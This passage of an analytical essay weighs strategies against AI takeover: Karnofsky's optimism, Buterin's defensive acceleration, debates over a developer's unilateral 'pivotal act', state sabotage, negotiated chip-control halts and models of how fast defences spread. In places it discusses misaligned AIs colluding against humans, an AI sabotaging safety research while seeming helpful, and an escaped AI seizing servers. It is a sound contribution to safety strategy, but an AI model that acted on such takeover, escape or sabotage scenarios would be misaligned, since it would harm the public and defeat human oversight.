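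He supports his general optimism with history, arguing that most successful human efforts look like disasters from close up. His examples include the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the price of solar power, and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He expects society's handling of AI to look just as bad, with good measures left unused and safety rules full of loopholes. But flawed measures can still help, just as a bed net with large holes still stops some mosquitoes and may keep the person under it from catching malaria.

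These examples show that successful efforts are often messy. Karnofsky's argument depends on how often messy efforts succeed, which can't be estimated from a list of successes alone. The smallpox campaign and the solar industry also had decades in which to fail and try again. Humanity might have only a few months after the first dangerous AI appears, and a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

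Karnofsky replies that takeover by AI is a fairly specific event, so whoever is certain of it should carry the burden of proof. He and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a small improvement is worth. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x measures how favourable the situation is. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the chance of success from 50 to 73 percent, but moving it from −7 to −6 raises the chance only from about 0.09 to 0.25 percent. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is near the bottom of such a curve, where modest measures achieve almost nothing, while Karnofsky thinks it is somewhere in the middle, where they achieve the most.

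### Karnofsky's view in 2025

In July 2025 Karnofsky went over the same ground in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked how far the world was from a rational response to the arrival of AGI, Karnofsky said humanity's handling of it was probably close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. He still thought there would probably be a happy ending, even if people kept doing a horrible job. The episode's written summary puts the odds of one at roughly 50/50 if humanity remains reckless. The risk is enormous on either estimate, and Karnofsky called taking it irresponsible.

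Karnofsky works for Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and is married to its president. Wiblin notes that the marriage gives Karnofsky a large financial stake in the company, and Karnofsky himself said he was not neutral. Someone in his position has an interest in believing that a company can race to build AGI, take some precautions, and leave the world safer. He held much the same view in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, but he was already married to its president then. It makes sense to give his odds little weight and judge his reasons separately.

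Karnofsky had become more pessimistic about politics since 2023. That year, leading scientists and the heads of the top AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. He had thought the world was starting to take the danger seriously, but then fairly moderate attempts at regulation met fierce hostility and failed.

Technical developments had made Karnofsky more hopeful. Some early writing on AI described it advancing from the level of a chimpanzee to a slow-witted human to Einstein with almost no pause. Karnofsky thinks events have refuted this. He estimates that AI had passed the level of a slow-witted human by 2023, and that researchers then had at least two and a half years with systems that were capable enough to be worth studying but too weak to take over.

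Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that companies may move faster than governments. While he was at Open Philanthropy, it paid campaigners to ask food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A handful of protesters was often enough to get a promise, and he estimates that companies have kept about half or more of these promises. Changing the law would have achieved more for the animals, but it was far harder. The campaign worked because cage-free eggs cost the companies little, and Karnofsky wants to find AI safety measures that are similarly cheap. Wiblin objected that xAI had kept operating and hiring after its chatbot began praising Hitler, so bad publicity may not sway every developer. Karnofsky agreed that some would lag behind, and said he saw no way to make the risk really low without government policy.

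### Technology that favours the defender

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change what institutions have to cope with by speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. His proposal is called defensive acceleration (often written "d/acc"). Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, report that he divides these technologies into four kinds. The first two are large-scale physical protection, including satellite internet that keeps working when an attacker has cut the cables, and protection against disease, such as vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. The other two cover computer systems and information.

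Buterin also has a political reason for this. He argues that countries protected by mountains or sea could be free and open to trade, while people on the open steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Better defences would give the whole world similar protection, so fewer people would feel they needed a strong ruler to keep them safe. For someone who distrusts both governments and AI companies, that is a large advantage over a pivotal act.

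He has prioritised different defences at different times. In early 2025, according to the trade outlet Bitcoinist, he stressed computer security. He wanted software mathematically proven to do what its designers specified, programs that run in isolation so that a hijacked one can't reach the rest of the machine, and secure hardware. Against misinformation and panic, he suggested prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices reflect what they collectively expect.

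By July, Buterin was writing mostly about disease. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario in which AI overpowers humanity around 2030. He grants that people were slow in 2025, and that large parts of government still ran on pen and paper. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in the same time. He also describes possibilities he calls full science fiction. Tiny filters might clean the air inside people's noses and lungs, and an automatic system might turn the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for adjusting the immune system against it.

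Buterin's argument is a fair complaint about any forecast in which attackers get all the benefits of AI and defenders get none. Buterin shows that the defences would be technically possible by the time of the attack, but not that anybody would have installed them. A hostile AI can build without permission, while an AI installing air filters needs the consent of every landlord. Cheaper filters would help, and so would a government that bought them for schools and hospitals before an emergency.

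The official proposals described earlier start with other measures. The International AI Safety Report stresses infrastructure and the detection of AI-generated content, and the Singapore Consensus includes monitoring AI and responding to incidents. Most of these measures depend on someone noticing a problem and responding well, possibly within days. Air filters work even if the health ministry fails to act, but millions of people have to install them first. Someone who doubts that institutions will act well should probably prefer filters if there are ten years to install them, but monitoring if there is only one.

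### Whether the numbers, the defences and the time would be enough

Christiano's, Karnofsky's and Buterin's arguments all depend on there being many well-behaved AIs. Karnofsky imagines that the three most successful companies take decent precautions, a second group takes fewer, and a third group takes none. If the careful companies' AIs run most of the economy, he expects them to detect and stop the dangerous ones, much as police usually contain criminals even though criminals obey fewer rules. He admits that this works only if the careless companies are behind the careful ones.

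Careful developers can lose even a large lead if carelessness lets others grow faster. Suppose careful developers control 90 percent of the world's AI and double what they have every year, while careless ones control 10 percent and double theirs every six months. The careless developers catch up in a little over three years. So the careful developers have to use their lead to slow the others down, by controlling chips or enforcing standards, which they need governments to do.

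Having many AIs doesn't help much if most of them are misaligned. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* reports that when people say competing AIs will keep one another in check, Yudkowsky often replies that the AIs will cooperate with each other and not with us. Karnofsky partly agrees. He thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs wanted power, even for different reasons. The argument that competing AIs will keep one another in check therefore depends on alignment being practical enough for most developers to use, which is a stronger assumption than that one project has solved it.

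Karnofsky struggles to think of a historical case in which attackers with 1 percent of a society's resources destroyed the other 99 percent. Wiblin replies that engineered disease might be an exception, since a terrorist could try every available AI until one helped. Thiessen argues that an AI guarding a house can't just wait for burglars, because another AI could cut off the electricity or destroy the guard's processor with a laser from a distance. Thiessen thinks the guard would need to control a large part of the world to be safe. That follows if the guard works alone, but if the power company and the neighbours also have trustworthy AIs, each can guard its own part, as people do now.

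Buterin argues that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Otto and SammyDMartin hold that an attacker who wins in a single area may need nothing else. Who is right depends on whether the loss is final. A country can rebuild its computer networks if its people survive, but it can't bring back people killed by a plague, however secure its computers are. Karnofsky replies that even a plague might not be final. If aligned AIs greatly outnumbered hostile ones, a fairly small number of human survivors might be enough to defeat the hostile AIs, and a hostile AI that foresaw this would have less reason to attack. He may be right, but most people would already have died before such a victory.

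*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises a problem that superior numbers may not fix. If many people control AIs that can improve themselves, each owner may fear that whoever attacks first will win, and so have a reason to attack early. The danger is severe if one surprise attack can disarm everyone else. If the victims could still strike back, waiting would be safer, as it has been for countries with nuclear weapons. Hardening the world could therefore reduce both the temptation to attack and the damage from an attack.

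The time available may matter most. A commenter on *The Problem* points out that if AIs about as good as humans exist for several years before vastly better ones, the better ones will arrive in a very different world from ours. *The Problem*, which states the pessimists' case, gives reasons to expect a shorter gap. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human in three days. Go is unusually easy to practise, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. But an AI that does AI research could also improve quickly, and Karnofsky accepts that there may be only months between AIs of human ability and far more capable ones.

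He thinks a few months could be enough, provided the AIs in that period can do a great deal of useful work and can't yet take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a period the "sweet spot". A million copies working at human speed for three months would do 250,000 years' worth of one person's work, and copies that ran ten times faster would do 2.5 million. Alignment research could use nearly all of that work, since most of the research happens on computers, and so could the search for security holes. But the extra work would do little to shorten a vaccine trial that has to follow patients for six months, and the town councils would still have to schedule a night to stop the pumps.

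## Whether failing institutions justify decisive action by one developer

Even if governments and firms would be too slow to protect the world, a developer with an aligned AI has to compare the chance of survival if it attempts a pivotal act with the chance if it supports slower, collective measures. Pessimism about institutions lowers the estimate for collective measures, but it may also lower the estimate for a pivotal act, since the same governments would have to react sensibly to it.

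### Comparing the chances of survival

Let c be the chance of survival through collective measures, s the chance that a pivotal act succeeds and the world stays safe afterwards, and r the chance of survival if the attempt fails. The total chance of survival with an attempt is s + (1 − s)r, which must exceed c for the attempt to be the better option. If c is 20 percent and r is 5 percent, s must be above about 16 percent. If c is 5 percent and r is 1 percent, s must be above about 4 percent.

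If a failed attempt did no harm, r would equal c, and even a tiny chance of success would justify trying. But a failed attack on other countries' computers could start a war, destroy the trust that collective measures depend on, or release an AI less aligned than its makers believed.

Success also requires that the AI is aligned well enough for very powerful work, that the developer keeps control of it until it is ready, that the act stops every rival, and that the rivals cannot start again. If each of these four conditions had a 60 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, s would be about 13 percent. Having an aligned AI helps with the first condition, but perhaps less than it seems to, because an AI that safely repairs software may not be safe at the level of power that a pivotal act needs.

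### The exchange of 2022

In two 2022 essays, Critch accepts that careless rivals are dangerous but rejects the conclusion that the first developer of AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He writes mostly about the years before anyone could do that. A company will probably have other startling capabilities before it has AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the company would not have to do everything by force at the last minute.

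Critch's main objection is that the plan does damage long before anyone acts on it. A company that means to attack its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate that, and some of them will leave and talk. Competitors who hear of the plan may fear for their property and even their safety, and cut corners to build their AI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the company's chief executive should be nervous too, because an employee willing to violate other firms' property for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

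The developer therefore has to judge the plan to act as well as the act itself. Most developers that adopt such a plan will never get the chance to carry it out, but all of them may alarm their rivals. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of getting that far, and the act would then work half the time. Collective measures offer a 20 percent chance of survival, which falls to 15 percent if the plan alarms rivals and to 5 percent after a failed attempt. At the decisive moment, acting gives about a 53 percent chance of survival, compared with 15 percent for waiting. But adopting the plan years earlier gives only about 19 percent overall, slightly less than the 20 percent from never adopting it. If the three survival figures for collective measures were a tenth as large, adopting the plan would be better, at about 6 percent against 2.

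John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. He argued that anyone defending joint action would have to show either that acting alone would not reduce the risk of extinction much more than acting together, or that it would be bad enough to justify accepting a much higher risk. He doubted that governments would respond to demonstrations of danger, since they had not banned gain-of-function research. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that have to come before it.

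Wentworth was right that a list of drawbacks is not a comparison, but his own estimate, that governments were about a hundred times less likely to succeed than a lone developer, is a very strong claim. If the developer had a 10 percent chance, governments would have a 0.1 percent chance, and he gave no calculation for either figure. He also compared only two ways of carrying out a pivotal act, ignoring the chance that many partial defences would be enough. About a year later he conceded that he should lose some credit for the comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still did not expect a ban.

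Critch suggested that humanity, rather than AI companies, should develop tools for destroying computer hardware in an emergency. Yudkowsky replied that this was obviously impossible in practice and told Critch to try something easier first. Critch admitted that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might side with Yudkowsky, but he didn't think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

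Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to be able to perform one should do so. In the first example above, this would raise the overall chance of survival to about 23 percent if nobody became alarmed. But the commenter wanted to spread the idea as a norm, and rivals who heard of it would have some of the same reasons to be afraid.

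### The day after

One of Critch's readers asked what the developer is supposed to do after melting the world's GPUs. The reader expected every government to treat the developer as an enemy, and countries to rebuild their chip factories. The reader concluded that the developer would need an AI able to defeat every army, and would then have to become a world government or take control of the existing ones. Someone replied, agreeing that melting the chips would not be pivotal unless something prevented people from making more, and suggested AI-driven propaganda or tiny, very hard to eradicate machines that keep destroying GPUs. The reader expected people to find ways around the machines' criteria for recognising a GPU.

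This objection weakens one of the main reasons to favor a pivotal act, which is that a developer might align an AI for one narrow task without solving alignment in general. An AI that has to win a war, calm the public and help govern for years must be trustworthy in a very wide range of situations.

The United States had a similar problem after it built the atomic bomb. *Winning arms races*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, points out that getting the bomb first made everyone else want one, especially the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed attacking Moscow at once, which might in theory have preserved the American lead, but the United States was never going to do it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Gwern also rejects the answer that the AI will think of a solution, because the only workable ideas it has may be ones the developer has already refused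 to carry out.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer a competent worldwide body to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks a small group may have to end the immediate danger, but should then leave humanity's long-term future to a process that allows for moral progress. To show why such progress matters, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their own morals for all time.

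That is a good standard for judging a developer's plans, but it gives outsiders little protection. As Christiano pointed out, a group with enough power to enforce one policy on the world can enforce any other. Nobody could make the group keep a promise to hand that power over.

### How states would respond

The developer's own government might intervene first. One commenter on Yudkowsky's placeholder expected that as soon as the team acted, the nearest authority would arrest them, confiscate their AI and use it for other purposes. Backing from a small state such as Singapore might not prevent this, since larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and its builders.

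Foreign governments could act even earlier. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state races to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, it may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and use the AI to overpower its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. They could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil the training, and eventually bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none should think it can gain by trying.

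A careful project would be no safer from sabotage than a reckless one. News that an American company had solved alignment might even worry Beijing more, because an AI that obeys its operators makes a better weapon. Governments that are bad at protecting the public may still be quite good at sabotage. A state too disorganised to fit air filters in its schools could still wreck a data centre, because a rival's bid for dominance threatens officials' own power, which on Yudkowsky's theory should make them work harder.

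Sabotage is an unreliable way to keep the world safe, though. The saboteur has to discover the project in time, which is easier with a huge data centre than with a new algorithm, and the victim may retaliate. Sabotage may also only delay the project, as when Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet computer worm had broken. But even unreliable sabotage can affect the developer's decision, because an even chance that some state will stop the project halves the chance that the developer's pivotal act succeeds.

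### Whether the developer would do any better

An AI developer is an institution too, with managers, investors and competitors. Yudkowsky drew up six requirements for an adequate AGI project in 2017:

- The people with legal and practical control of the AI are trustworthy.
- The project can keep dangerous research to itself.
- It can stop thieves from taking the AI, including foreign governments and its own staff.
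- It has a credible commitment to the good of everyone, ahead of profit or national interest.
- Its people understand how hard alignment is and how it can fail.
- It has enough money, staff and computers to keep up with its rivals.

Some of these requirements conflict. A company that needs billions from investors has less freedom to ignore profit, and strict secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the people in control deserve trust. If a project had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, it would have about a 26 percent chance of meeting all six.

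Soares gives a reason to expect better. He thinks alignment is so difficult that a team that solved it would already have shown unusual competence and good sense. This argument is persuasive if the solution takes years of patience and restraint. But if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, as Karnofsky thinks it could, an ordinary company might have an aligned AI.

One of Critch's commenters asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased when weighing the risk of acting too soon against the risk of waiting. One reason is that the most confident team will tend to act first, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that their AI is ready for a pivotal act, the chance at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent.

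In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries about the opposite mistake, that the people in charge may not have the nerve to act. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build chip-destroying machines. It would have to sabotage other projects by breaking into their software, then monitor the world for new ones, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to try this, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by doing so. Ethical people would tend to hold back longest, so the worst actor may strike first.

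After discussing the essay with readers, Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI would attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if it was risky. He hopes the act will be a global moratorium. Those groups would share the benefits of their AI to win over other governments, and use the AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

### The case for a negotiated halt

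Governments could also agree on a halt before anyone has such an AI. People who favour this may distrust institutions as much as Yudkowsky does. They conclude that governments should start early on one enforceable agreement, because governments may not respond well to a long series of emergencies.

Critch's "pivotal processes" are one version of this idea. He imagines an immune system against dangerous AI, built from devices that can disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse. Some organisations could design and build the devices while others installed them in different countries, so that nobody gained control of the whole system. One commenter objected that this only makes the careful developer less likely to cause a disaster itself, and that if the extra steps slow that developer down, someone else may cause one in the meantime. The objection is much weaker against a halt that applies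 to careless developers too.

Otto Barten argues in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) that unless somebody performs a pivotal act, the world will need rules against careless AI projects even after one developer has solved alignment. He reasons that governments able to enforce those rules against almost everyone could also enforce them against the leading companies, and so keep the world safe even if nobody ever solved alignment. He thinks this will be difficult, but more likely than a developer solving alignment in time and then successfully carrying out a pivotal act.

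Stopping every developer, rather than almost every developer, may add little work for inspectors but be much harder for politicians, because the leading companies are rich and influential. But equal treatment could make an international agreement easier, since China has little reason to accept a rule that lets only American companies continue.

A commenter on Barten's essay thinks well-aligned AIs would make a ban unnecessary, because they could run industry and security forces, expand into space, and gain such a lead in resources that no later AI could threaten them. Barten replied that most people would be frightened of AIs with that much power and want to rein them in, whatever the experts told them.

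The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now argues for a halt as well. Some years ago, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt, backed by force if necessary. Researchers at the institute have also drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI, track chips to check that countries comply, and ban some kinds of research. The researchers believe that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new methods of building AI could make it less effective. They admit that the political will does not yet exist.

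### Whether a halt needs the competence that is missing

Few companies make advanced chips, so a worldwide halt to AI needs fewer people to cooperate. This partly answers the fair objection that governments that can't promptly approve a baby's medicine are unlikely to be able to stop a technology worldwide. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both countries can inspect. The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can.

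The largest data centres use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Sales records would lead inspectors to most of the remaining chips. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the chips in total. The technology to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to prepare.

The group also calculates that a country which hid the other 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage from them. That estimate depends heavily on how fast research continues. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, 1.5 percent of the chips could do the work of the entire original stock in less than four years. A halt should slow this progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but the two governments would probably have to police research as well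 as hardware.

They would also have to maintain the agreement. Alexander notes that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore uses the agreement to gain time for alignment research. The two countries would let AI advance under joint limits until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. For roughly the next ten years, closely guarded AIs would work on alignment and other problems.

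Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices, though it tries to have other countries act realistically, so it is not a forecast of how governments will behave. It suggests that China might agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, put the odds of a good future built on international coordination and verification at roughly 25 to 30 percent.

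Governments are sometimes good at counting chips and inspecting buildings. The politics are harder, because two rival governments have to agree before the danger is obvious to everyone and then resist companies that expect to make fortunes.

People disagree about what would create that political will. The commenter who doubted the need for a ban thinks the biggest obstacle to one is doubt about whether AIs will be misaligned, so research that demonstrates the danger would help most. Barten finds that the public readily believes an AI could turn against humans, but people doubt it will soon be powerful enough to take over. If he is right, further progress in AI should weaken that doubt. The commenter replied that visible progress also makes governments keener to get the most powerful AI first.

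An enforcement system strong enough to prevent unauthorised AI would be dangerous too. Another reader of Barten's essay argued that keeping this up for centuries would take a regime more stable than any state in history, and that its rulers could use its surveillance against dissidents. Barten expects democracy and free expression to survive, with new limits on some industries and researchers. The objection is much stronger against a permanent halt than against one of ten or twenty years. It also applies to a developer that takes control alone, which would start with no legislature or court able to restrain it.

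Failed negotiations would probably do less damage than a failed pivotal act. If talks broke down, governments might still have a register of chips and better tools for inspecting data centres, and the developer would still have its AI. Few governments would be willing to negotiate with a developer that had tried and failed to attack their computers. The main drawback of trying negotiation first is the time it takes. A developer with a six-month lead could use all of it waiting for a treaty, and by then a careless rival might have built an AI that nobody could stop.

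## How much time a defence needs to spread

Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on what the developer wants to protect. Six months is plenty for an update to reach most of the world's web browsers, which install updates automatically, but it may not be enough to put new air filters in one large hospital. Judging whether a defence will be ready in time requires comparing two periods. The *defensive window* runs from the first AI able to build strong defences to the first dangerous AI that those defences must withstand. The *deployment lag* runs from when a defence becomes possible to when it protects most of what it should.

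The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a similar window, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It opens when the leading developers' systems show what attackers will soon be able to do, and closes when attackers can get such a system themselves. As in the earlier example of the 100,000 chips, a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

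*How powerful AIs get cheap* compares this to cryptography. The American government kept a near-monopoly on strong codes for about thirty years, while the necessary computers cost millions of dollars, and lost it once cheap machines could run the same methods. The essay argues that defences probably could not keep up with dangerous AIs that had become as common. Toner is more hopeful, and wants society to use the delay before such AIs become common to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm that an AI capability does at a given level of spread.

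Toner is writing about people who misuse AI, though. She is much less confident about adapting to an AI that tries to take power itself. Such an attempt could happen inside the leading company before the technology becomes cheap, so there might be much less time to adapt.

### From discovery to rollout

The lag has four stages. In *discovery*, someone finds out what would work, such as a repair for a flaw or the design of a vaccine. In *decision*, the people in charge judge it safe, permit it and agree to pay for it. *Construction* means making it in quantity, and *rollout* means getting it to everyone who needs it.

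AI shortens discovery the most, because much of that work is reading, calculating and writing code. Discovery also needs only one success. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) used the term "best-shot" for public goods where everyone gets the largest amount that any one person provides. A vaccine design is a best-shot good, since the whole world can use it even if only one laboratory succeeds. A developer with an aligned AI could be that laboratory.

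Decisions still depend on people. An AI can check a trial's statistics in minutes, but a regulator is still responsible for the result. Faster discovery can lengthen the wait for a decision. If the volunteers who maintain a program can review 50 repairs a month and an AI sends them 500, the queue grows by 450 every month. They could let another AI review the repairs, but only if they trust it.

Construction takes almost no time for software, which only has to be copied. Physical defences take longer. AI can design a better factory, but people still have to pour the concrete and wait for the machines. Governments can save time by overlapping the stages, for example by paying for a factory before the regulator has approved the product, as several did during covid.

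How much AI helps a defence spread depends on the people who have to adopt it. A software fix can arrive overnight if computer owners have already agreed to automatic updates. Without that kind of agreement, someone has to find the money, shut down equipment or persuade nervous patients to accept treatment.

### A model of exposure

A simple model shows how these stages combine. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Let the window last T months, let the three stages before rollout take D months altogether, and let rollout halve the unprotected share every h months. When the dangerous AI arrives, the share still exposed is

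2^(−(T − D)/h)

as long as T is larger than D. If it isn't, rollout has not begun and everyone is exposed.

If the window is 12 months, discovery takes four months, and decision and construction take two each, rollout starts after eight months (D = 8). If the unprotected share then halves every two months (h = 2), it halves twice before the window closes, leaving 25 percent exposed. If AI cuts discovery to two weeks and decision and construction to six weeks each, D falls to 3.5 and only about 5 percent remain exposed. But if the unprotected share halves only every six months, about 37 percent remain exposed even with the faster start.

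Faster invention helps little when rollout is slow. Even if AI cut D to zero, a halving time of six months would leave 25 percent exposed, the same share as in the first case, where people took eight months to get started but then adopted the defence quickly. A developer facing slow rollout should probably spend less effort on inventing the next defence and more on making the last one easier to install.

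The exception is a very short window. If the dangerous AI arrives after six months, a defence that needs eight months of preparation protects nobody by then. Cutting the preparation time D to 3.5 months would protect more than half of users if h is 2, and about a quarter if h is 6.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that the last users adopt a defence as readily as the first. Suppose instead that four fifths of organisations halve their unprotected share every month, while the remaining fifth take a year to halve theirs. After 8.5 months of rollout, about 12 percent of all organisations are still exposed, nearly all of them in the slow group. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls such slow adopters "trailing-edge organizations". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle with even basic security, so better AI defences may exist but not be widely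 used when people need them. Attackers can search for organisations that are still exposed. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that attackers did this in 2026, when AI agents broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, through flaws made public only days before.

Sometimes a defender can avoid rollout altogether. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of SQLite, a database program. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed, and repaired it before the new version came out, so users didn't have to do anything. Buterin expects developers to routinely use AI to find the flaws in all their important software before they release it. That would help greatly with new software, but old programs already in use, such as one running the pumps at a waterworks, would keep their flaws until somebody replaced them.

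### When 95 percent is enough

Whether a defence can succeed while 5 percent of its targets remain unprotected depends on the defence. Vaccines are the clearest example of one that can. If a person with a disease as contagious as measles would infect about 15 others in a population without immunity, a fully effective vaccine that reaches 95 percent of people cuts that to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the vaccine reaches only 75 percent, each case infects nearly four. The unprotected 5 percent must be spread fairly evenly, though, because an outbreak can continue in a town where most people have refused the vaccine.

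Air filtration works in much the same way, and it also multiplies the benefit of other measures. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases to a quarter, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it to a third, and that simple ways of strengthening the immune system could cut it to two thirds. Together they would cut it to an eighteenth, enough to stop measles. If 5 percent of infections would have happened in buildings without filters, the combination would still just about stop measles. At 25 percent it would not, although it would stop many diseases that are less contagious. An engineered disease could be worse than measles, and Buterin accepts that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

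DNA-order screening is a *weakest-link defence*: it fails if any one part is left unprotected. If 19 out of 20 suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can still buy from the twentieth. Screening still helps, because an attacker who doesn't know which supplier doesn't screen will probably approach one that does first and may get caught. A capable AI is more likely to find the supplier that doesn't screen, or to help its user make the DNA without a supplier.

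Monitoring large AI projects is also a weakest-link defence, since a single unmonitored project could build the dangerous system, but it involves far fewer parties. In the exposure model, going from 20 holdouts to one takes a little over four halvings, or about 9 months if h is 2. Going from 1,000 to one takes about ten halvings, or about 20 months. The last holdout may also have a reason for refusing that waiting won't remove. For example, a government may want the dangerous system for itself.

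Whether software repair has a weakest link depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to shut down one particular power station succeeds only if that station is among the unrepaired 5 percent. An escaped AI looking for any computers to run on has a much easier task, because 5 percent of a million servers is 50,000, which may be more than it needs.

| Defence | What usually takes longest | If 5 percent stays uncovered |
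|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Trials, factories and persuading people | Usually a success |
| Air filtration | Installation, one building at a time | Usually a success, combined with other measures |
| Software repair | Owners of old systems | Success against an attack on one target; often failure against an AI that can use any computer |
| DNA-order screening | Getting every supplier to take part | Failure against a well-informed attacker |
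| Monitoring of large AI projects | Agreement between governments | Failure, though perhaps only after the hidden project has caught up |

### The sweet spot

Spreading defences is one of the jobs AI could do during the window. Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) groups these jobs under three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it.

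In the essay before it, Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight for finding it, and capability restraint is the willingness to stand still until it has melted. Hardening the world counts as safety progress because it removes some of the ways an AI could gain power.

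Carlsmith thinks that if AI speeds up work on more capable AI much more than it strengthens these factors, people will probably lose control unless they show a lot of restraint. He hopes to avoid this by using AIs during the sweet spot, when they can already help greatly but can't yet overpower humanity.

The sweet spot lasts longer if it is wider or if AI passes through it more slowly. Defences can widen it. If people repair most of the world's software, an AI has to be more capable before it can take over, which leaves more time to install the air filters. This is a good reason to start with defences that spread quickly, even if slower ones would eventually do more. Carlsmith calls the stage after the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could overpower people and everyone is relying on them not to want to.

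Carlsmith considers three objections the most fundamental:

- People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is any good, and so be unable to get good work from it.
- An AI that wants power may do good work on everything else while sabotaging the work on safety.
- Any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, in which case there is no sweet spot. Yudkowsky's claim about weak AIs is a version of this.

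He also worries that AI may learn to speed up AI research well before it can help much with safety, that the sweet spot may pass too quickly, and that companies may not devote enough of their AIs' time to safety.

These objections are stronger against some uses than others. Engineers can test a software repair, and sometimes prove mathematically that it does what it should. A health ministry can test a pathogen detector on harmless samples. So even people who wouldn't trust an AI to do alignment research, which is harder to check, could reasonably use it for some kinds of hardening.

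Wentworth complained in the comments that Carlsmith's categories describe how people argue about AI better than they describe future AIs. He added that each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can build safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this in the earlier essay but kept the model simple on purpose. Wentworth's point matters a great deal for the deployment problem, because a careful company could be well inside the sweet spot after a careless rival has left it.

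### Lengthening the window

In the exposure model, a longer window can reduce exposure more than faster invention can. If a defence takes 3.5 months to invent (D) and the exposed share then halves every 6 months (h), lengthening the window from one year to three reduces that share from about 37 percent to 2 percent.

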